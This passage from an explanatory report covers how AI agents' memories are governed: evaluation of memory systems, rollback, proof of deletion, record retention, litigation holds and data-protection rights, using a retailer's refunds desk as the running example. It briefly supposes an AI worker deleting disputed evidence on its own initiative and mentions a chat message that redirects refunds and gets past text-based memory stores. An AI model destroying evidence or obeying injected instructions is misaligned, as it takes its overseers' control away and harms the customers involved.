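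| Invariant | What it requires | A breach at the refunds desk |
|---|---|---|
| Authority monotonicity | An entry influences an action only under a permission still in force, and permission never widens silently | The worker uses a £500 limit that a manager granted for one sale week and has since withdrawn |
| Scope non-expansion | Handling an entry never extends it to new people or tasks without approval | A summary turns one customer's medical exception into a rule for everyone |
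| Deletion propagation | Deletion reaches every derived copy | (b) is gone, but "generous handling" remains |
| Provenance preservation | Condensing an entry keeps enough of its origin to check it | The summary of (b) drops the ratings |
| Rollback traceability | Each action points back to the entries that justified it | Nobody can list the refunds that (b) influenced |

The Always-On Evaluation Protocol (AOEP) tests whether software respects these invariants. It gives a memory system a series of events one at a time, such as a restart, two conflicting instructions, a withdrawn permission or a deletion request. Each event carries details that an ordinary note lacks: a unique key that identifies repeats of the same request, a counter that goes up whenever permissions change, and a trust label that distinguishes a user's instruction from text that a tool returned. At the end, the test asks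 the system neutral questions and checks independently whether the invariants held, without relying on the system's own claim that it behaved properly.

The protocol gives two scores. One counts the positive duties the system fulfilled, such as recording a deletion, reporting which permission is now in force, or flagging a conflict. The other counts the leaks it avoided. With a single score, a system that remembers nothing would have looked better than it should, because it has nothing to leak. The pilot used nine patterns of events.

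| System | Duties met, of 15 | Leak checks passed, of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference program that applies the protocol's rules | 15 | 41 |
| No memory | 0 | 41 |
| Stored text, with three different ways of fetching it | 7 each | 40 each |
| Facts extracted by a model, in the style of Mem0 | 4 | 38 |
| Mem0 itself, run locally | 3 | 36 |

The three text stores scored the same, although one gave the model the latest events, one gave it all the events and one gave it the most similar events. They could answer questions that only required reading, such as whether someone had deleted a value, but failed when the answer depended on a record that nobody had kept, such as the current permission. Mem0, a widely used memory tool, did worse because its extraction step reduced the structured events to bare facts. In two cases it also kept private or untrusted addresses available, including a billing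 address that the user had asked to delete.

One longer episode resembles the refunds desk, with a rule about approvals, a chat message that tries to redirect a refund, an outdated request that the system retries, and a customer who wants a saved card deleted. Across this and two other realistic episodes, the reference program met all nine duties, the text stores met four, and the Mem0-style store met two. The text stores also let the attacker's redirection through.

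These results are weaker evidence about products than they appear. The reference program follows the test's own rules, so its perfect score shows only that the duties are achievable. The other systems had nowhere to keep a permission counter or a deletion ledger, and the models reading their memories were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't added those fields to a store of extracted facts and repeated the test. If doing so raised the scores to near 15, the remedy would be better record-keeping rather than a different kind of memory. They didn't test Anthropic's stores or Copilot, but an employer could recreate the refund episode in whichever product it is considering.

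### Derived entries

Lin and colleagues set out a similar standard, Verifiable Memory Governance, with five requirements that a system must meet all at once. It must check permission before each write, trace each entry to its origin, return entries only to those allowed to see them, restore earlier states, and limit what remains after deletion. Like the AOEP's double score, the standard guards against systems that pass by being useless. The agent must reach a preset minimum score on legitimate tasks, and that minimum must be higher than the agent can score with its memory turned off.

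The tracing requirement covers summaries and merged entries, where existing systems are weakest. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues reviewed, 153 dealt with provenance, but mostly as a log that software writes once and never uses again. Repairing an error requires a record that someone can follow from the faulty entry to everything made from it.

Lin and colleagues report an experiment by Shang and colleagues in which agents learned new skills from earlier ones, some of which were harmful. Removing only the harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance, while also removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all of it. An employer that fixes only the entry it has found should likewise expect to recover little.

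On paper, MemOS is better prepared for this than Mem0. Lin and colleagues compared the published designs of the two products in a survey. Mem0 records creation times in one variant and keeps outdated relations for reference, but its design specifies no rollback and no dedicated check on who may write. MemOS describes provenance, versions, access scopes and snapshots. The survey has a conflict of interest because it shares authors with MemOS, and the comparison covers only designs from 2025. Neither product has undergone the tests that the framework calls for.

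### Rollback

Restoring old memory is less simple than it sounds, because some later changes should survive. Lin and colleagues express this as

restored memory = P(memory at the earlier time)

where P applies the erasures and access rules in force today. Suppose the retailer finds in July that dozens of notes have gone wrong and restores the store as it was on 1 June. If the customer had (c) erased on 10 June, the restored store must not contain it. A plain copy of the June files would bring back her diabetes, along with the access of anyone who has since left the refunds team.

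Restoring the memory can also trigger a second payment. Ding and colleagues describe how an agent that restarts from a saved point partway through a task may reword its payment request. The payment system then treats the request as new, and the customer gets two refunds. The remedy is to record each irreversible action when it happens and, after a restart, reuse the recorded result instead of sending the request again.

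Research on rolling back memory has barely begun. Of the works Ding and colleagues reviewed, none from before 2025 offered any form of rollback, and only 9.5% of those from 2026 did. They found none that reported how often recovery from corrupted memory succeeded or what resources it took. An employer can't yet compare vendors' recovery from published figures, and would have to time a trial recovery itself.

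### Proof of forgetting

An audit trail can prove that someone gave the command to delete (c), but not that the information is gone. Lin and colleagues propose to measure what remains. Testers put many direct and indirect questions to the system after the deletion, and it passes if

probability that a question exposes the deleted content ≤ ε

with ε, the tolerated risk, fixed beforehand. The testers also need to show that the questions did expose the content before the deletion, since otherwise a failure to find it means nothing. If 300 independent questions reveal nothing, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/300, or 1%. That holds only for the kinds of question they asked and the parts of the system they could reach.

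This is evidence but not proof. Ding and colleagues found no research that could prove an entry was gone from every index, summary and later action that had drawn on it. They also cite a demonstration that a provider asked to remove data from a trained model can secretly keep the data and still pass a verification check. The retailer can question its worker about the customer's illness, but that won't reveal copies on the vendor's machines that the worker never reads. For those, the retailer has to rely on the vendor's word or an inspection.

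## Retention: what the law requires to be kept

Even a retailer that could prove it had deleted an entry might have had no right to do so. Some laws make organisations keep certain records for years, and organisations that expect a lawsuit may have to keep records they could have deleted a week earlier. Legislators and judges developed most of these rules before agents had memories, so employers have to work out for themselves how the rules apply.

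### How public bodies decide what is a record

In records law, a document's use matters more than its form. A minister's decision written on a napkin is a record, while a brochure that an official brings home from a conference usually isn't. Officials may destroy records only under a retention schedule. Because the schedule is set in advance, nobody can later decide that an embarrassing file is no longer needed.

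The US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* applies both ideas to AI. Fischer (2026), the government's acting chief records officer, sent it to federal agencies on 21 August. Using an AI platform doesn't in itself create a record. Agencies should consider whether they used the material in official business, relied on it in a decision, circulated it, built it into their systems, controlled it, or need it for business or legal reasons. The guidance gives these examples, among others.

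| Material | Probably a record | Probably not a record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Saved in an agency system and circulated or used for official purposes | Kept only so that the employee can look back at it |
| Output | Saved in an agency system and used in official business | Research results that nobody used |
| Data | Copies of agency records used to train AI | Bought data that must go back to the vendor after training |
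| Audit trail | Captured for an investigation | Left in the AI system and never acted on |
| Software | Written for the agency, or a commercial product modified until its code is unique | An ordinary commercial product such as ChatGPT |

An agency may destroy AI records only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. The schedule depends on what the AI helped to make, so an email written with AI follows the rule for emails. An agency can destroy a *transitory* record, which it needs for less than 180 days and not for any financial or legal obligation, as soon as the record is no longer useful. It can destroy an *intermediary* record, which is used to create a later record, once that later record exists. Material that isn't a record needs no schedule.

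The National Archives of Australia leaves more to agencies' judgment. In *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies*, it asks them to weigh the risks when deciding which outputs to keep, along with the prompts, inputs and sources behind them.

### The four entries at a public agency

The American guidance mentions neither AI agents nor their memory. The five common uses of AI it describes all begin with a person asking for something, such as a summary or a first draft. The National Archives may issue more guidance as new uses emerge, but until then a federal agency, such as one running the refunds desk, would have to apply the general test.

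Entry (a), the refund rule, is a policy that governs official business, so the agency must keep it. The official copy is probably in a policy file, but the agency should also keep the copy in the memory store, because that is the one the worker loads and follows. If the two ever differ, only the worker's copy can explain the refunds.

Entry (b), the worker's note about ratings, is harder to classify. The guidance excludes rough notes that an employee keeps as reminders, provided the employee doesn't circulate them or rely on them in a decision. The note could have passed for such a reminder when the worker saved it. But the worker then loaded it and granted the late toaster refund, and may well have relied on it in doing so. On the most natural reading, the note became a record that afternoon, even though its text hadn't changed.

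The hospital stay in (c) explains why the agency accepted a late return, so the record of it belongs with the papers on that return and should be kept as long as they are. The shorter wording, without the diagnosis, would serve the same purpose.

Entry (d) is the clearest case after (a). An agency's policies must ensure that it documents substantive decisions reached orally, including by telephone, and (d) may be the only written evidence of one. The regional manager's denial doesn't change this, because if the worker refused refunds on the basis of the note, the agency acted on it, whatever was said on the phone.

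Three parts of the guidance fit memory badly. Under one, an agency hasn't necessarily received information that a vendor's platform "passively" retains until the agency captures it in its own system and uses it for official purposes. An AI worker's software fetches its memory entries every day to do the agency's business, so the agency would be wrong to conclude that this memory is outside the law because it sits on a vendor's machines.

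The rule on intermediary records could do more damage. When software condenses (b) into "generous handling pleases customers", it uses one text to create another, so an agency might think it could destroy (b) at once. That makes sense for a draft that nobody acted on, but little sense for a note that has already influenced a payment, because the summary omits the ratings that would show what is wrong with it.

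Under the use-based test, an agency may also learn too late that it needed to keep an audit trail. The trail becomes a record when the agency captures it for an investigation, but if the agency lets it expire after 30 days, there may be nothing left to capture when someone starts asking questions. An agency should therefore assume from the start that it will need the trail for any AI worker that makes decisions about people or money.

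### When the duty to preserve evidence begins

The American guidance does not cover evidence for lawsuits. Other rules do, and they also apply to private companies. A note can matter in court even if no archivist would call it a record.

Suppose the kettle customers sue in a US federal court. The retailer had to preserve relevant evidence from the time it could reasonably foresee the lawsuit, which may have been well before anyone filed a complaint. The committee note to Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37, reproduced in EDRM's *Rule 37*, tells courts to consider how much warning the party had of a lawsuit and of what information would matter in it, and to avoid judging this with hindsight.

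If a scalded customer threatened to sue on 10 May, the duty to preserve evidence had certainly begun by then. Letting software shorten entry (d) in April would not have breached that duty, but letting it do so on 2 June would have destroyed evidence. The customers' lawyers might argue for an earlier date. Entry (d) mentions a supplier who hasn't paid for cracked kettles, so the retailer could perhaps have foreseen some kind of dispute as early as March.

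Once the duty begins, the retailer needs a legal hold. Courts expect the hold to involve more than a memo to staff. According to *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs*, a July 2026 survey by the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, an organisation must suspend routine deletion, make sure the recipients understand the hold, and check that they comply. The duty also covers data on a vendor's machines, so the retailer has to find out whether it can stop the vendor's automatic deletion or must export the memory instead.

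### What Rule 37(e) punishes

Rule 37(e) covers the loss of electronically stored information. It doesn't create the duty to preserve, which comes from older case law, as Grimm (2015) explains for the Federal Judicial Center. Before a court can act under the rule, it must find that:

1. the party should have preserved the information for litigation that it anticipated or was already in;
2. the party lost it by failing to take reasonable steps;
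3. nobody can restore or replace it through further discovery, the process in which each side obtains evidence from the other.

The court's response depends on harm and intent. If the loss prejudices the other side, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting both sides tell the jury about the missing note. The court must find that the party that lost the information *intended* to deprive the other side of it before it may presume that the information was unfavourable, instruct the jury to that effect, or decide the whole case against that party. Gross negligence isn't enough. The committee reasoned that a careless party can lose helpful evidence as easily as harmful evidence, so a court can't infer from a careless loss what the evidence contained.

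### Why an agent that rewrites its notes is a problem

An ordinary deletion setting is easy to describe and to switch off. If a company deletes emails after a year and its lawyers announce a hold, the IT department stops the deletion. A memory system may have no such setting. The refunds worker might keep (d) for months and then merge it with another note because the two looked alike, at a time nobody at the retailer chose and perhaps without anyone noticing.

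Under the committee note, the routine, good-faith operation of a computer system counts in a party's favour, but the prospect of litigation may require the party to interrupt it. A retailer that knows its AI worker rewrites old notes, and lets the rewriting continue after the customer's threat on 10 May, would struggle to show that it took reasonable steps to preserve them.

Intent is harder to deal with, because Rule 37(e) concerns what the party intended, and the worker isn't a party. If the refunds manager leaves the condensing software running in the hope that (d) will disappear, a court could attribute that intention to the retailer. But malicious inaction looks exactly like neglect. The worker might also delete (d) on its own initiative and log the reason "disputed, could cause problems". A court would then have to decide whether the log entry shows anything about the retailer's intent.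 An employer can avoid the argument by removing the worker's power to delete as soon as the hold begins.

The requirement that the information be irreplaceable may help the retailer with some losses. A phone log can still show that the regional manager called on 3 March, and a recording of the call would be better evidence of what was said than the note. But the old version of the note may be the only record of what text the worker had loaded when it refused the customers' refunds.

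The worker can keep learning during a hold. Under the committee note, a party may choose a cheaper way of preserving information if it is substantially as effective as a more costly one. The retailer could copy the whole store on the day of the hold, save every later version, and let the worker keep using and editing the live store.

A legal hold can fail through an honest mistake. When the New York Times was suing OpenAI, its lawyers ordered a hold on the logs of ChatExplorer, the newspaper's internal tool for using OpenAI's models. According to Kilpatrick Townsend, the employee responsible thought the system already kept those logs for a year. It kept them for 90 days, and some were lost. The court imposed no penalty because the logs weren't relevant to the case. A refunds manager could easily make the same mistake about a platform that promises to keep old versions of an entry for only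 30 days.

### The OpenAI orders

That lawsuit has also produced the best-known rulings on keeping AI conversations. The Times and other news organisations, which accuse OpenAI of infringing their copyright, wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their articles. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI didn't say in its later answers that it would do so without an order. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025), she ordered it to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete. This applied even where a user had requested the deletion or privacy laws might require it.

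OpenAI asked the court to narrow the order and lost twice. In June, District Judge Sidney Stein called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

The order lasted less than five months. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which both sides had agreed to, ended the duty to save new logs on 26 September. OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to websites the newspapers had named. The agreement left the parties' duties under Rule 37(e) unchanged,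 so OpenAI still wasn't free to delete whatever it chose.

The dispute then moved from keeping logs to handing them over. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that on 5 January 2026 Stein upheld orders to produce 20 million chats with users' identities removed, a small sample of the tens of billions that OpenAI keeps. OpenAI had offered to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work, but Wang rejected that and Stein agreed with her, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Stein also rejected the argument that producing the logs would invade users' privacy. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it had a filter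 to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text.

In July the news organisations asked for sanctions, and their lawyer accused OpenAI of "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). The motion alleges that OpenAI deleted conversation logs and concealed for two years that it could search its logs and training data for the plaintiffs' work. In response, Wang told the parties to propose a timetable for their arguments, according to *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026).

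### Krafton's deleted chats

The Delaware case *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026) involved only a few conversations. Krafton, a South Korean games company, had bought the studio that makes *Subnautica* and owed its former owners up to $250 million more if sales went well. In mid-2025 Krafton's forecasts showed that a large payment was likely. Its chief executive asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying, and Krafton followed most of the advice, which included locking the studio out of its publishing platform. On 16 March 2026 the judge ruled that Krafton had broken the contract, and quoted ChatGPT's plan at length.

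The chief executive admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs. One of the deleted chats was about whether Krafton could cancel the payment. The judge could still tell what ChatGPT had answered from a surviving Slack message, in which the chief executive complained to a colleague that ChatGPT was now telling him cancellation would be difficult.

Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger (2026), in *How a Buyer’s AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, note that the opinion sets no new legal standard for AI. They think the deletions could matter more in the second phase of the case, which will decide whether Krafton owes damages. Delaware's courts have their own version of Rule 37(e), under which reckless destruction can also bring the most severe sanctions. Tosch Hoggatt, Goudiss and Hoschander report in *Court of Chancery Imposes Sanctions for Spoliation of Signal Messages*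 that in May 2026 the same court imposed sanctions in another merger case over lost messages on Signal, an app that can delete messages automatically.

### Do these rulings reach memory?

The OpenAI orders and the Krafton opinion concern chat logs, which record what a person typed and what the model answered. Neither decides what an employer must do with an agent's memory. The legal principle seems to apply to memory too, because Rule 37(e) covers electronically stored information of any kind, and Kilpatrick Townsend found no court that had set a special standard for AI material. If the kettle customers ask why the worker refused them, a note telling it to refuse is clearly relevant.

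Memory can be better evidence than a chat transcript, because a memory entry, together with a record of when the software loaded it, shows what information the worker still had available months after somebody provided it. An entry can also remain after the chat it came from is deleted. If a Krafton executive had deleted a conversation but forgotten the assistant's saved note about it, the other side would still have had a summary to request.

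But the summary would be the software's account. (d) is weak evidence that the regional manager gave the instruction, since the worker may have misheard him or dropped a condition, but it is strong evidence of why the worker refused refunds, even if the manager never made the call. The retailer's lawyers should treat these as separate questions, because arguing that the note is unreliable about the manager's instruction does not justify destroying it.

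The scale also differs. OpenAI could argue that keeping billions of strangers' conversations was a burden. A 20-megabyte memory store fits on a cheap memory stick, so the retailer could hardly argue that keeping a copy is disproportionate.

A court order or legal hold could still miss an agent's memory because of how it is worded. Wang's order covered "output log data", and a company could argue that an agent's private note is neither an output nor a log. Kilpatrick Townsend recommend that holds also cover documents that summarise prompts or outputs, which would include many memory entries. It would be safer to name the memory store, its old versions and the read records, and then to test the hold, since Microsoft's legal holds at one time didn't cover Copilot's memories.

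### Rules that fix a period

A legal hold lasts as long as the dispute. Other rules set a minimum period whether or not anyone is suing.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. These duties start in December 2027 for systems used in the high-risk areas the Act lists, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

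The Act doesn't say whether the system must log changes to an agent's memory. There is a good argument that it must, because the logs are meant partly to help identify substantial modifications, and a memory edit might be one. An employer whose agent helps to choose whom to promote should therefore log memory changes along with the agent's recommendations. Even if these rules covered shop refunds, six months would be short for the kettle claim, since a log from 3 March could be deleted in early September.

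Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is a better fit for memory that changes. It requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves, to keep business communications for three years and ledgers for six. The rule used to require firms to store electronic records in a format that nobody could overwrite or erase. Since 2023 a firm may instead use a system that permits changes, provided it keeps a complete audit trail with the time of every modification and deletion, the person responsible if there is one, and enough information to re-create the original.

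Under that option, a broker's AI worker could rewrite an entry every hour as long as the firm could rebuild each required version. The SEC has explained that the option applies to the final records firms must keep, not to every draft. A note that a client prefers short emails would probably not be covered. But if a note were the firm's only record of a client's order to sell, the firm would have to keep it, and would be unwise to store it only in the AI worker's memory.

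A refunds desk isn't subject to Rule 17a-4, but the retailer could adopt the same principle and let the live memory change freely, as long as the earlier text is always kept.

### What to keep when memory changes every day

The retailer could preserve a memory that changes daily by saving every version of every entry, copying the whole memory store each night, or saving only the entries that the software loads for a decision. Suppose the store holds 10,000 entries of two kilobytes each, 200 of them change every day, and the worker handles 500 refunds a day, for each of which the software loads ten entries.

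| What the retailer keeps | Added in a year | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every version | 0.15 GB | The exact wording at any moment | Which entries the software loaded |
| A full copy each night | 7.3 GB | The whole store as it stood each night | Text that somebody wrote and replaced on the same day |
| The text loaded for each refund | 3.7 GB | What the worker had in front of it | Everything the worker never loaded |

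At 2p per gigabyte a month, even a year's nightly copies would cost less than £2 a year to store. The cost of storage therefore shouldn't decide which method to use, and the most complete method also takes the least space.

Nightly copies miss any error that the worker saves and corrects between two copies. The worker could save a bad lesson at ten in the morning, use it on 40 refunds and correct it by six that evening, and no copy would contain the bad lesson. Nightly copies are still useful as a backup and for checking that nobody has tampered with the version history.

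A rule to keep only the entries that led to action would be close to the National Archives' test. But if the worker loaded ten entries before a refund, the retailer would in practice have to keep all ten, because nobody can be sure which ones affected it. The retailer would also lose entries that matter because the worker didn't use them. Suppose the worker had noted in February that several kettles leaked boiling water, and the software never loaded the note. Customers scalded by the kettles would want that note, because it could show that the retailer had the warning and did nothing.

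The best choice is to save every version and keep a short read record for each refund that points to the versions loaded. At 100 bytes for each entry loaded, the read records would add about 0.2 gigabytes a year. Together, the saved versions and read records can show what the worker had loaded for any refund, and they preserve the warning it never saw.

The main expense of keeping every version is paying someone to read them. At 200 changes a day, the retailer would accumulate 73,000 versions in a year. A lawyer who spent a minute on each at £100 an hour would cost about £120,000. If the provenance and read records narrowed the search to 600 versions connected with kettles, the cost would fall to £1,000. Good labels save far more money than early deletion would, though a longer history is riskier to hold.

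So the retailer shouldn't keep every version forever. A customer in England generally has six years to sue for breach of contract, so that is a reasonable period for keeping rules such as (a), instructions such as (d), safety warnings, and any lesson the software loaded for a refund. After a year, the retailer could delete lessons that the software never loaded. It should delete entry (c) much sooner, once the return is settled and any complaint about it is closed, and data protection law may require it to do so even earlier. Whenever a claim becomes likely, the retailer should place a legal hold on the relevant entries to suspend their deletion. Its lawyers should decide when to lift the hold, rather than the refunds manager whose decisions the entries record.

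## Deletion: what must be erased and whether it is gone

Once the retailer has settled the late return in entry (c), it no longer needs to know about the customer's hospital stay for diabetes. An employee deletes the entry from the memory store. Whether this erases the diagnosis depends on the software, because "delete" can mean at least four things.

When a customer deletes an entry, the software may only hide it, so that the AI worker stops loading it but the text stays in the store. It may remove the entry from the live store but keep the old versions, or remove those as well. Or it may also remove every derived copy, which is probably what the customer thinks deletion means.

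### Following one diagnosis

By the time the employee deletes (c), the diagnosis has spread to four other places. A weekly summary reads "three late returns accepted, one after a hospital stay for diabetes". The search index holds an embedding of the original sentence, and last night's backup holds a copy of everything. The worker has also written itself a procedure: "After a hospital stay, accept late returns without asking for proof, as for the diabetic customer in order 4417."

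| Where the diagnosis was | Entry hidden | Live entry deleted | Old versions deleted too | Derived copies deleted too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live entry | Remains | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Old versions | Remains | Remains | Gone | Gone |
| Weekly summary | Remains | Remains | Remains | Gone |
| Search index | Remains | May remain | May remain | Gone |
| Backup | Remains | Remains | Remains | Gone |
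| Learned procedure | Remains | Remains | Remains | Gone |

Deleting a memory may not remove its embedding from the index, because some databases only mark the embedding as deleted and leave it in the file. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, point out that software can recover much of a text from its embedding. They also read the code of Mem0, the memory tool that scored poorly in Ding and colleagues' pilot, and found that its delete command writes the deleted text into a history table.

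The retailer should rewrite the procedure rather than delete it. Without the order number and the diagnosis, it is a general rule about hospital stays that identifies nobody. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, uses *content residue* for text that stays readable and *behavioural residue* for a lasting influence on decisions. The behavioural residue here is harmless because it only makes the worker kind to people who have been in hospital. If the worker had instead learned to distrust returns from diabetics, the retailer would need to remove that lesson, even though it names no one.

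Such procedures are easier to stop early than to clean up later. Shang and colleagues' experiment with harmful skills showed that removing only the source achieves little. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026), they propose that each new skill start in a holding tier, where it can't influence the agent's decisions until it passes checks.

Sessions that are already running can also hold the diagnosis. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) reports tests in which deleting the stored record did not change what the agent leaked, because the value was still in its answer, summary, plan and cache. The retailer should therefore restart any session that has loaded (c).

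### How much deleted information comes back

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, planted random codes in chat histories that a model then condensed into key facts. The summaries happened to omit most of the codes. When the researchers deleted only the original messages, they could still recover about 21% of the codes from the summaries, the same share as with no deletion. When they also rewrote, emptied or redacted the summaries, they recovered none. The deletion test covered only 50 cases, but it suggests that whether the summaries are cleaned matters more than which method is used.

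Information can also survive in pieces. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents invented secret codes, deleted the source record and asked one direct question. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the right code in 68% of one set of 200 cases and 64% of another. This is unsurprising because the summary in this test joined the original records word for word. In a second experiment, no complete code remained, but its three parts and a public rule for joining them did. Three models then rebuilt the code in 62% to 99% of cases. Removing or rebuilding every summary that drew on the deleted record reduced recovery to zero, though the test had a perfect record of which summaries those were.

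A secret is harder to erase when other entries imply it. After the retailer erases (c), its memory store might still show that the same customer bought a blood-sugar monitor, asked for a delivery to a hospital ward and wanted a cool bag for insulin. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 secrets into long conversations, along with messages that implied them. Deleting the messages that stated a secret made the assistants much worse at answering questions about it. But the same models still worked out 85% to 99% of the secrets when given the surviving entries directly. After a model chose ten more messages to delete for each secret, 39% to 76% remained recoverable.

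The researchers designed every secret to have such a trail, so these rates don't show how common trails are in real memories. The retailer can't remove every clue, since it may need the record of the blood-sugar monitor for its accounts. But it can stop the worker from loading a customer's old purchases when she asks about something else.

Pictures are easy to overlook too. The customer might have sent a photo of her discharge letter, with nothing to link it to (c). *MemLeak* (2026) tested memories containing images. Following the recorded links between items reduced leaks after deletion from 48.7% to 12.0%. Using a model to then search the remaining images for related content reduced leaks to 2.0%, but the model flagged 21% of those images for removal.

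Asking the agent to forget is the least reliable method. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems with 135 such requests, made in ordinary conversation. To pass, a system had to lose the information even under trick questions, keep unrelated memories and still be able to learn similar facts. No system passed on more than two requests (1.5%). The standard is strict, but most systems failed because the request never triggered a deletion. One system saved the request like any other message, so a customer who wrote "please forget my diabetes" would have added another mention of it. The retailer should send such requests to a person or program that can run the deletion command.

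### Testing whether it is gone

Lin and colleagues use the term *verified forgetting* for passing their question test, which sets a fixed limit on exposure. The result depends heavily on how the testers ask the questions and what they count as exposure.

Saleh and colleagues compared each agent with a twin that had never received the secret. The twins never produced the secret, so the other agents' correct answers could not have been guesses. The retailer's twin would be a copy of the worker with (c) replaced by an invented customer's ordinary late return. If the worker mentions diabetes and the twin doesn't, the deletion has failed.

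The testers should also bypass the worker's own search, as Zhang and colleagues did. In one of their systems, the assistant answered 24% of the questions through its normal search and 99% when given the surviving evidence directly. Testers who only questioned the worker would have missed most of what was left, and a different search tool or a later software update might make it retrievable.

Automatic scoring can also hide a leak. In part of Saleh and colleagues' study, the scoring program found no disclosures by a model called Mistral because it checked the wrong field for the answer, but the raw replies contained the secret in 77 of 104 cases.

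The test can undo the deletion, because a worker that reconstructs the diagnosis may save it again. When the researchers let Qwen write the recovered code back to memory, it repeated the code in a new session in all 76 cases where it had recovered it, compared with 64 without the write. The retailer should therefore test a copy of the worker and destroy the copy afterwards.

Finally, the testers need to check whether the system deleted anything else. Xie and colleagues found that one system, LangMem, had deleted facts nobody had asked it to forget, including a user's street address.

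### Erasing copies without finding them

Backups are a problem for all these methods, because searching every old backup for one sentence is impractical. The usual solution is to encrypt each entry with its own key and destroy that key when the entry must be deleted, which makes every copy unreadable. But any summaries of the entry remain readable, because they are encrypted with different keys.

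Ameur and colleagues solve this by making the keys depend on each other:

key of a summary = H(keys of everything the model saw while writing it, a secret value for that summary)

H is a one-way function that turns its inputs into a new key. To forget (c), the system alters its master secret so that it can still produce every other entry's key but never the key to (c). Without that key, nobody can compute the key to any summary made from (c), or to anything made from that summary, so the software doesn't have to find the copies.

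In a test of the method, the attacker had every file and the system's current keys. In ten long conversations, the attacker recovered 70 of 71 forgotten secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when each item had an independent key, and none when the keys were linked.

The disadvantage is that the system also loses summaries that never mentioned the secret, if the model could see it while writing them. When the system forgets a random share *p* of all messages, the chance that a summary made from *f* messages survives is about

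(1 − p)^f

If 1% of messages are forgotten, a summary of four messages has a 96% chance of surviving (0.99⁴), while a summary of 130 messages has a 27% chance (0.99¹³⁰). The measured losses were close to what these odds predict, at 3.8% of derived memories when the model read four messages at a time and 73.0% when it summarised whole sessions. The retailer could therefore have its software summarise a few messages at a time, and use the remaining messages to rewrite any summaries it loses.

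Linked keys can't erase a detail that someone already copied out of the system, such as in an email to a courier. They also don't help if the customer mentioned her diabetes in a second conversation and the retailer erases only the first. And if someone orders the deletion by mistake, the data can't be restored from a backup.

### Removing information from weights

All of this is far easier than removing a fact from a model's weights. The information in (c) has a location in the memory store, and it is easy to make a copy of the worker without the entry. In the weights, one fact can be spread over many numbers that also serve other purposes. The dependable way to remove it is to retrain the model without the data, which is far too expensive for one customer. Cheaper *unlearning* methods adjust the existing weights, but the result is hard to check.

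Research on coordinating changes to a model's weights with changes to its memory is at an early stage. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* counts only three direct studies of unlearning in agents, and just one of them coordinates the two. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) says that an agent may use its tools to find deleted information again. For example, the refunds worker could delete (c) and then read the same diagnosis in the complaints system.

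The retailer can mostly avoid the problem by ensuring that nobody trains a model on its memory store. If the vendor trains one on it, the customer's rights may also apply to her data in the model. CNIL, the French data protection authority, notes in its announcement *AI* (2025) that European data protection law often applies to models trained on personal data, because they can memorise it.

### What the people described can demand

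That law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain has kept in largely the same form. It protects any living person whom the data identifies, even if they never spoke to the AI worker. The customer in (c) has several rights under it.

She can ask for a copy of what the retailer holds about her (Article 15), which should include the worker's notes and its guesses about her. She often has to do this first, since she can't object to an entry she doesn't know exists. She can have mistakes corrected (Article 16). She can have data erased if the retailer no longer needs it, if she withdraws the consent the retailer relied on, or if the retailer had no lawful basis for it (Article 17). The last ground may well apply to her diagnosis, because health data needs a special justification and the worker simply saved it from a chat. The retailer normally has a month to respond.

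But the retailer should erase the diagnosis without waiting for her to ask. Article 5, which also contains the purpose limit that applies to reading (c), requires the retailer to keep no more data than the purpose needs, and for no longer than necessary.

The regional manager also has rights over (d), since it is about him. If he says the entry is wrong, he can have a statement added to it, and he can demand *restriction* under Article 18 while the retailer checks. The retailer may then keep the entry but use it for little besides legal claims. It would already meet this demand by keeping (d) unaltered but not loading it for refunds. The manager probably can't have the entry erased while the kettle claim continues.

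### Whether the employer or the vendor must answer

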